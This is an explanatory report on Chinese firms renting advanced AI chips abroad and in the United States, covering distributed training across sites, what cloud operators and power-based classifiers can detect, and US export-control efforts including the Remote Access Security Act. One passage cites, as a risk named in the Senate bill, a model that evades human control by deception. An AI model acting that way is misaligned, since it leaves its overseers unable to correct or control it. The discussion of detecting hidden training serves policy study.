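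Lawful rental makes smuggling harder to notice. A cloud company has an ordinary reason to order thousands of chips, and while rental was legal, having Chinese customers was not evidence of a crime. Inspectors had to confirm that the servers were real and still in the building. A dummy server may pass a visual check, so a more reliable test is to run a calculation on it.

### Renting inside the United States

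Before November 2026, a Chinese company could also lawfully rent chips in an American data center. Feith mentions Ashburn, Virginia, as one place where this happens, but names no customer. Tan thinks it is probably happening but acknowledges that there is much less information than for third countries. He suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers.

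The two kinds of rental also differ legally. Chips bound for a foreign data center have to leave the United States or cross a foreign border at some point, and BIS can set conditions if the shipment needs a licence. When an American data center buys chips from an American seller, there is no export, so no licence is needed. Tan points out that this holds even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company.

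The download is also different, because weights on a server in Virginia are in the United States and sending them to Shanghai takes them out of the country. Such weights are subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. This has made little difference in practice, since no entry in force required a licence for them. BIS's 2009 opinion also left unclear who would have had to apply for one.

### How much computing, and how much it mattered

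Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The nearest figure is an independent estimate, cited by Feith, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. The estimate covers only chips smuggled into China, so it doesn't measure rentals abroad, though people sometimes use such numbers as evidence about the cloud.

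Together, the INF Tech and Tencent rentals are equivalent to about 39,000 H100s, which is 6 percent of the median estimate for smuggled chips and 2 percent of the implied total. The true volume of rentals must be larger, though it is unclear by how much, because this figure leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and any customers journalists have not discovered.

Tan reports a forecast that the Southeast Asian data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. The long contracts suggest that Chinese companies expected to depend on foreign data centers for years, but these figures don't measure how much AI training they have done there. The forecast covers every kind of data center work, including video streaming and office software, and reserved capacity may go unused.

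Even a small share of computing power can matter a great deal if developers use it for training, which benefits most from large clusters of the best chips. Once a company has downloaded the model's weights, it can serve users in China with weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, which Feith describes as useful for running AI models at scale. A company could therefore rent chips abroad for a few months of training and do most of its other computing at home.

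The claim that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models mainly on chips rented abroad is the strongest evidence that rental contributed to Chinese AI. DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that, at least in 2024, a Chinese company could also build a leading model without Blackwells. It was trained on H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Neither case shows how much worse Alibaba's or ByteDance's models would have been without rented chips. The two companies might have trained smaller models, waited for Huawei's chips or bought more smuggled ones.

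## Training spread over several sites, and what operators can see

INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips were in one Indonesian data center, where an inspector could count them. A rule that sets a threshold for each site or customer works best when large training runs each take place at a single site. Most have been done this way, because chips that train a model together normally have to be close together. Since 2023, however, researchers have trained single models across several distant sites, sometimes over ordinary internet connections.

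### Why chips need fast links

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every group of chips uses a copy of the model and a different batch of text, and computes how to change the weights so that the model predicts that text better. Researchers call this list of changes, with one number per parameter, a gradient. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps all the copies identical. The next step cannot begin until this is done, so a single slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

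A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide it among several chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth within each step. The chips update each other multiple times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the links inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes a second and those between servers at tens of gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte.

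Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, and a step takes 10 seconds. If they exchange a full set of numbers at every step, they need a very fast connection:

10 billion × 2 bytes × 8 = 160 billion bits

160 billion bits ÷ 10 seconds = 16 gigabits per second

If they exchange the same data only every 500 steps, they can take 5,000 seconds over it:

160 billion bits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 32 megabits per second

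For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, the two figures are about 1.1 terabits per second and 2.1 gigabits per second. A 10-gigabit link could carry only the second. Both figures are for one transfer in one direction. A common method of averaging sends about twice as much over each link, but compression can greatly reduce the amount.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for exchanging data rarely is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which comes from Google DeepMind. One round works like this:

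1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site uses the average to update the old weights, and the next round starts from the result.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start and θₘ for the weights at site m after its local steps, the average over M sites is:

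Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

For example, a weight might start at 1.00 and end at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. It fell by 0.10 and 0.04, an average of 0.07, so simple averaging would give a new weight of 0.93. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which moves a weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produces much better models than simple averaging.

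The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) nonetheless found that eight groups of chips could train a model as well as the ordinary method while communicating 500 times less. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Using results from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single site to train a model of the same quality.

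Later versions reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids a burst of data at the end of each round. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the sites train without waiting for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have reported, and a site that breaks down catches up later.

SparseLoCo divides each site's update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 bits needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per number. Each site adds what it left out to its next update, so the smaller changes are delayed instead of lost.

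### The largest runs so far

Companies and volunteer networks have used these methods, or related ones, for the following runs.

| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines, over the internet | Chips computed 82% of the time |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Over the internet | Not given |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, over the internet | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
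| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, over the internet | 63% of a single site's output per unit of computing |
| Google DeepMind test, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 test | 340 billion | Two data centers about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of a single site's speed |

Covenant-72B is the largest of the internet runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. It gives the connection limits as 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The upload limit is hard to reconcile with the 70-second average, because a compressed update for this model is about 16 gigabits and would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits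 a second. The limits may have applied to each chip, in which case participants had much better connections than a normal household.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent and Consilience 24.2 percent, so Covenant-72B is a large improvement in training over the internet. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

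Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards, whose owners could join or leave at any time. They split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no participant had the complete weights. Over 40 days, the model learned almost as well as one in a single-site reference run. The network was 63 percent efficient, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same amount of text.

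Google's results are more relevant to companies that rent data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training the 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. In other experiments, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. A simulation with eight data centers needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. The published quality comparisons go up to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show what would happen with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

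NVIDIA trained its much larger model on 3,072 chips at one site, then repeated the training across two. It kept most of the memory-related traffic inside each data center and sent the rest between them in small pieces while the chips were working. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports that the two-site run reached more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. This was a test of speed. A company with its own fast connection between two sites is also in a very different position from a volunteer network.

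*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own clusters from communities that train over the internet with no central control. Linking clusters is already routine for some developers. *Multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained its Gemini model across multiple sites, and describes Google's method as synchronous. Power shortages give companies a reason to spread training over more sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

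### How far internet training is from the frontier

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. This gives about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, which trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and about 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project that is training a model on 18 trillion tokens with donated computing power. That model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so its run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly five times as many as Covenant-72B.

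Commercial developers are much further ahead. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about one-thousandth of the computing used for the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The biggest active network for training over the internet had about one three-hundredth of the training capacity of a leading data center. That same month, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could repeat the training of GPT-4 23 times a month. Leading sites have grown since then, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

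Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to collect an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, close to GPT-4's scale but well below today's frontier.

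The more immediate problem for export controls is a company with several medium-sized clusters. It doesn't need thousands of volunteers, and the calculation for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size suggests that a few gigabits a second between sites might be enough. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) studied this possibility for European governments in *Pooling Europe's compute* and concluded that distributed training adds no chips but can combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work into one useful resource. The same would apply to a Chinese developer that rents clusters in several countries.

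### What an operator can observe

The company that owns the rented chips has the best information. It knows the name on the account, who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. These records put an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done, even if the operator never looks at the customer's programs. Suppose a customer uses 2,048 H100s without interruption for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds:

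2,048 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Real training uses only part of a chip's theoretical speed. At 30 percent, the share that Epoch AI assumes for frontier sites, the customer could have completed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the Marin run requires. The operator can't tell from this figure whether the customer trained one model, trained fifty small ones or ran a model that answered questions from the public. It also can't tell how much computing the customer rented from other operators.

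Network equipment records how much data enters and leaves a data center, when, and where it goes, but encryption hides the content. A single-site run produces heavy traffic between machines inside the building and very little outside it. A DiLoCo run adds repeated transfers of roughly the same size to the same few places. But an average of 32 megabits a second, or even 2 gigabits, is unremarkable for a large data center, and companies also send backups and databases between sites on a regular schedule.

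Power draw can also help operators distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, whereas power use during inference varies unpredictably. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which the operator had only about 3 percent of its power capacity to spare for training, compared with 21 percent for inference, because chips in a training run reach peak power at the same time.

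Some operators see less than this. In a co-location center, the landlord provides space, electricity and cooling for servers that belong to someone else. It can read the electricity meter but may have no access to the servers or to the list of people who use them. A volunteer network may have no operator in the usual sense. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and the project identified them by their accounts on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Those accounts could change owners. The participants' updates passed through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, but a storage company would see the files and not the chips used for training.

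### Telling training from other work

Several research groups have tried to identify training automatically. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. The most recognizable sign of training was the chip updating the weights.

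That accuracy applies to customers who are not hiding anything. A company that wants to break a rule has a reason to disguise training as inference, so Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which the chip's operator tried to do this.

An error rate of 3 percent can also be a serious problem if large training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 3 percent of each kind. It correctly identifies 97 training runs but also flags 297 other jobs, so about three out of four alarms are false. Repeated measurements would help, since a recording takes five seconds and a training run lasts for weeks. They would not remove errors that occur every time, such as flagging a scientific simulation whose power use resembles that of training.

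*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that earlier classifiers, which used technical data from the machines, were about 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. It warns that these results may not carry over to frontier training in a working data center, partly because laboratory tests usually measure one job at a time.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the harder case where one electricity meter covers a whole data center. It treats the total power draw as the sum of one main training run, several smaller runs and some fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It examines whether an observer can distinguish this total from that of a similar data center used mainly for inference. A training run gives the power draw a regular rhythm because the chips repeat the same step, but the smaller runs have rhythms in the same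 range.

A training run keeps its rhythm when it is spread across sites. With DiLoCo, each site still runs ordinary training steps between exchanges, so a classifier that works at one site should also work on each part of a distributed run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that authorities can detect training split among several providers if each provider can classify the work on its own machines.

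Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the answers is inference. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. A perfectly accurate classifier would label four-fifths of that computing as inference, even though all of it contributed to training.

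#### Privacy and confidential computing

Cloud companies could look more closely at what their customers run, but Tan notes that they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. A bank or hospital may choose a provider because it promises not to look. Measuring power use and chip hours is less intrusive than reading a customer's files, though a detailed enough power recording may still reveal something about the customer's work.

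Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data and programs in the processor's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read them. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100. It protects trade secrets from dishonest staff and hackers, but it also prevents a provider from checking a customer's statement that it is not training a large model. The provider still knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, and can measure from outside how much power they draw.

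### Counting by site and by customer

A threshold applied to each site separately misses a training run spread over several smaller sites. A regulator can add up the sites' capacity if one company owns them all, and BIS's November 2026 rule has a provision on linked data centers. If different companies own the sites, the regulator needs to know that those companies share a customer.

Counting computing by customer handles training spread over several sites better in principle, but each provider sees only its own share. Tan points out that foreign customers can split frontier training among several clusters and use shell companies to hide who owns the accounts. A provider in Malaysia and another in Japan might each accurately report a medium-sized customer without knowing that it is the same one. To see the total, someone would have to combine their records, and the two governments would have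 to agree to share them. Tan suggests auditing any customer that passes a certain amount of computing, but that would still require recognizing that separate accounts belong to one customer.

Chip hours are the most reliable basis for such a count, because a customer can't train a large model without using them. Classifiers are better suited to choosing which large customers to examine more closely. If a rule applied only to training, a provider would have to rely on a classifier or on the customer's word, and with reinforcement learning, there would be disputes over whether much of the computing counted as training.

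Distributed training does less to weaken controls on the total number of chips sold. A developer that splits training among four sites needs at least as many chips as it would at one site, and usually somewhat more because distributed training is less efficient. Limits on shipments to a country or group of buyers therefore still restrict how much training those buyers can do.

Lower thresholds would cover smaller parts of a distributed run, but also many more ordinary customers. Twenty participants with eight B200s each, the minimum for a full round of Covenant-72B, have a combined TPP of about 5.8 million, roughly half of the 12 million that BIS chose for its November rule. One participant has about 288,000. A threshold low enough to include that participant would also include any university department or company with a single modern AI server.

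## Attempts to control remote access, January 2024 to October 2026

Counting rented computing power is useful only if a government can legally identify who rents it or forbid the rental. Between January 2024 and May 2026, BIS took four steps toward doing so, while Congress worked on a new statute. None of this stopped an ordinary Chinese company from renting advanced chips to train a commercial model.

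### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The first step relied on emergency powers rather than export law. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad had been using rented American servers for attacks and moving on before investigators could identify them. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report certain AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two requirements in a proposed rule.

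The proposal covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. American providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had "substantial control" over it. If five investors each owned 20 percent of a Singaporean start-up, none would meet the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out who had substantial control. BIS asked the public how it should define that term.

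A provider would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The secretary of commerce would decide which models counted, perhaps by the amount of computing used to train them. American providers would have had to require the same checks and reports from foreign resellers of their services.

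This was mainly a duty to identify and report. Commerce could restrict or close accounts only after an investigation linked a country or person to malicious cyber activity. A Shanghai company training a large model in Virginia might have appeared in a report, but it could have kept training.

The proposal also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not cover them. A foreign cloud company that owned its chips and did not resell an American service was also outside the rule. INF Tech and Tencent rented from providers in Indonesia and Japan, so their deals would probably have gone unreported.

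BIS had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Some commenters predicted that skilled attackers would evade identity checks, and most worried about the cost. Others warned that strict measures against foreign accounts would send customers to providers abroad. BIS tried to limit the burden by letting each company design its own program around minimum requirements and by not requiring checks of national identity numbers.

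BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but Trump left his own 2021 order in place.

### The cloud terms of the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published a much more ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers and places that BIS considered safe. Officials reviewing an application would have considered the destination, the computing power and the security measures the recipient had accepted. BIS wanted the large clusters that train the most advanced models to be in countries with little risk of diversion or misuse.

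A worldwide licence requirement would have let BIS set terms for foreign data centers before they received chips. Operators could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to the security consultancy Coalfire, a validated data center had to keep a list of its customers in the AI supply chain. It also had to know whether anyone was using its chips for training and, if so, check that the necessary licences were in place.

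The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also added a warning sign, or "red flag", to the bureau's guidance for exporters. It addressed cloud companies that help a customer train a model whose weights would need an export licence. If the customer or its parent company was headquartered outside a listed group of countries, the bureau saw a substantial risk that the weights would end up somewhere that required a licence. If the customer then sent them there without one, the cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting the violation.

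This let BIS address rented training without claiming that training was itself an export, because the weights were a controlled item and the provider shared responsibility for what happened to them. The same reasoning applied to a data center in Virginia as to one in Malaysia, because weights can be sent abroad just as easily from either. But the control covered only certain closed models, so a developer that planned to publish its weights, as many Chinese laboratories do, would not have triggered the warning.

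Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The National Law Review noted that American technology companies had data center projects in affected countries, including Malaysia, Brazil and India. The companies and allied governments protested. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally removed most of the rule from the regulations eighteen months later.

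### The policy statement of 13 May 2025

Without the Diffusion Rule, BIS had little to say to a cloud company with Chinese customers. It filled part of the gap with a two-page document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement described three activities that could require a licence:

- Someone sends advanced chips to a cloud company, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
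- Someone transfers chips that a cloud company already has, by changing their use or user, knowing that they will serve the same purpose.
- An American person or company provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

Each case also required knowledge that the finished model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help develop weapons of mass destruction. Few rentals would meet this test, even though the statement warned companies not to "self-blind". A provider that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese bank training a fraud detector needs no licence, but it probably needs one if the customer is an institute of the Chinese military's intelligence service. The test is hard to apply when a commercial laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, because the military might decide to adopt the model only after it has been trained.

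With the second activity on the list, BIS introduced a new legal interpretation. It suggested that a data center could make an in-country transfer without moving its chips, just because the chips began to serve a different purpose. BIS called the statement an "update" to its earlier advisory opinions, which had treated providers of computing power as sending nothing to the customer.

BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule. The warning mattered to any foreign cloud company that hoped to buy more American chips, but it did not make ordinary commercial rentals unlawful.

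### The 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The Diffusion Rule incorporated an older requirement that exporters get a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not easily tell whether they still needed those licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026 that the license requirements did apply to these subsidiaries. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that BIS's policy of non-enforcement had never covered them. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said BIS's non-enforcement had made the clarification necessary. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reported a claim that Chinese companies had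 acquired hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime. McGuire also noted that BIS had not clarified whether it was enforcing the checks that TSMC is supposed to make on orders for AI chips.

The guidance did not restrict rental. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now needed a licence to buy a server, but it could still rent an identical one from a Malaysian company without one. BIS also told "bona fide" data center operators that, until further notice, they could keep using and servicing chips they already had.

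### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to solve the problem by changing the underlying law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, as well as some activities of Americans. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text of the House bill, H.R. 2683, which defines remote access by five conditions:

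1. A foreign person gets access to an item that is subject to American jurisdiction.
2. The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
5. The secretary of commerce has determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

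The bill then adds remote access to the 2018 Act's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties. BIS could require a licence for remote access to a chip, as it can for shipping one, and could punish both the provider and the foreign user for unlicensed access. A provider that carelessly gave access to a barred customer might face a civil penalty, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

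Latham & Watkins explain that if the bill became law, BIS would have to write regulations before it made any rental illegal. These would specify which items and users need a licence and how BIS would review applications. The Commerce Department would have to tell one committee in each chamber what risk a planned regulation addresses, how it would work and how it might affect the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

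The House had passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. That version was narrower in that it covered only items on the Commerce Control List. Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced the new bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

Some supporters described the bill inaccurately. The House text applies to any "foreign person", including a Canadian university, but Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that remote access meant access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill permits the administration to act but does not require it to, although Representative Gabe Amo said it "demands that the administration act".

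#### How the Senate bill differs

Baumgartner's description fits the companion bill, S. 3519, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would give BIS a much smaller power.

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything subject to American jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
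| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with an ultimate parent there |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
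| Duration | No end date | Ten years |
| Public report | None | Within one year, after a public roundtable |

A Chinese engineer visiting California who logs in to a cluster in Virginia could come under the House bill but not the Senate bill, because the engineer is in the United States. An engineer in Shenzhen who uses a hosted program to design gate-all-around chips could also come under only the House bill. The program is on the control list, but the engineer is using finished software rather than renting infrastructure.

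The Senate's risk test is also stricter. "Has demonstrated" seems to require evidence of existing harm or danger, whereas "could pose" allows BIS to act in advance. The Senate bill's examples include training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, carries out automated cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. It is unclear whether the secretary could make one finding for all use of a powerful chip or would need evidence about each kind of use. If each kind needs its own evidence, a Chinese company training a financial model might remain outside the control.

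The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, objects mainly to the limit on services. Its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* divides cloud computing into three standard categories, which are infrastructure, platform and software as a service. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and much of the software, and the customer supplies its data and code. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese developer that could not rent bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, possibly on the same chips.

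IAPS proposes adding platforms to the definition, including any managed service on which a customer can "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Like the Senate, it would cover only items on the control list, so that BIS does not gain power over ordinary software. The House bill appears to cover finished software too, which would let BIS control who may use an American AI model online. IAPS does not reject that power outright but wants Congress to define it carefully. In 2026, the administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models under rules on military intelligence, and IAPS found it unclear whether those rules covered remote use.

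The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee. It was still pending on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always enacts. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes efforts to put several export-control proposals into the defense bill.

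### Could BIS act without a new statute?

Supporters of the bill often say that BIS has no power over remote access. In its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action writes that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains a model on controlled chips. But Tan writes that BIS can already restrict what foreign data centers do with American chips by attaching conditions to the export license.

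Both statements can be true, because they concern different events. A login is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, at least on the view BIS had held since 2009. The delivery of the chip is an export. If a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 advanced chips, BIS could proceed as follows:

1. It requires a licence for the shipment, because of the destination or because of what the exporter knows about the chips' use.
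2. It grants the licence on condition that the cloud company screens its customers and refuses certain ones.
3. If the cloud company breaks the condition, BIS seeks penalties, refuses further licences or puts the company on the Entity List.

By January 2026, BIS had written such a condition into the rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Tan's remark four months later that BIS had not historically used this power was therefore slightly inaccurate, though BIS had not used it against rentals in Southeast Asia.

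After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, many shipments to Southeast Asia did not need a licence, so BIS had no licences to attach conditions to. It could write a new licence requirement for future shipments. Chips that had already arrived were harder to control, because BIS would have to argue, as it had in May 2025, that a data center changes the use of its chips when it takes on a certain kind of customer. The operator could reply that it bought the chips to rent them out and has done so ever since. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access under existing law, without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier rentals "contestable".

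A statute would settle this dispute by authorizing BIS to require licenses for remote access. BIS could also regulate a rental without tracing how each chip reached the data center.

#### Data centers inside the United States

BIS cannot use licence conditions against an American cloud company that buys its chips at home, since that sale is not an export.

The government's other powers over such a company are narrow. BIS can restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programs and military intelligence, and this power is the basis for the third activity in the May 2025 statement. The 2021 order allows identity checks and restrictions on accounts, but it concerns malicious cyber activity, and the Commerce Department never completed the rule that would have applied it. Neither power clearly covers a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia to train a shopping assistant.

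Tan warns that if BIS restricted only foreign data centers, Chinese companies might turn to American ones. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would prevent this, because their definitions do not depend on the data center's country. BIS can regulate many foreign data centers through the chips they import, so preventing a shift to American data centers is the strongest reason for a new statute.

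### Arguments over restricting access

The first argument for restricting remote access is consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), Senator Ron Wyden likewise objected to foreign countries getting around export bans by using servers over the internet.

Tan considers rented computing more than sufficient for training frontier models and analyzing intelligence, which are among the uses that most concern BIS. Renting is still more limited than owning, because a weapon that has to work on a battlefield cannot depend on a data center in another country. A provider can also close a renter's account, but this helps only if somebody has a legal reason to close it.

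How serious the inconsistency is depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. IAPS cites reports that China may have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which it says would increase China's access to advanced computing by about 60 percent. That percentage implies that China has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from other sources. If it has 2 million, as the smuggling estimate that Feith cited implies, the increase would be about a third. Opponents can point to the small size of INF Tech's cluster, but on either estimate, though both are rough, total rental is too large to dismiss on that basis.

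#### Bargaining power and retaliation

Each side claims that its policy would give the United States more leverage over China. Supporters argue that offering to sell China a chip such as the H200 gives the United States little leverage while Chinese companies can rent better ones abroad. They say China would have more reason to make concessions for the chips if the United States blocked those rentals. Tan adds that the new legal authority could be useful as a threat even if BIS never used it.

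The opposing view is that the government can cut off access only once. Doing so now would give up a tool it might need more urgently if Chinese AI becomes more dangerous, and would encourage China to replace American chips faster. But the threat of a cutoff loses value if China develops good substitutes anyway, so delay makes sense only if a future crisis is likely to come before those substitutes do. Bargaining over controls also weakens them, as the design-software letters of May 2025 showed.

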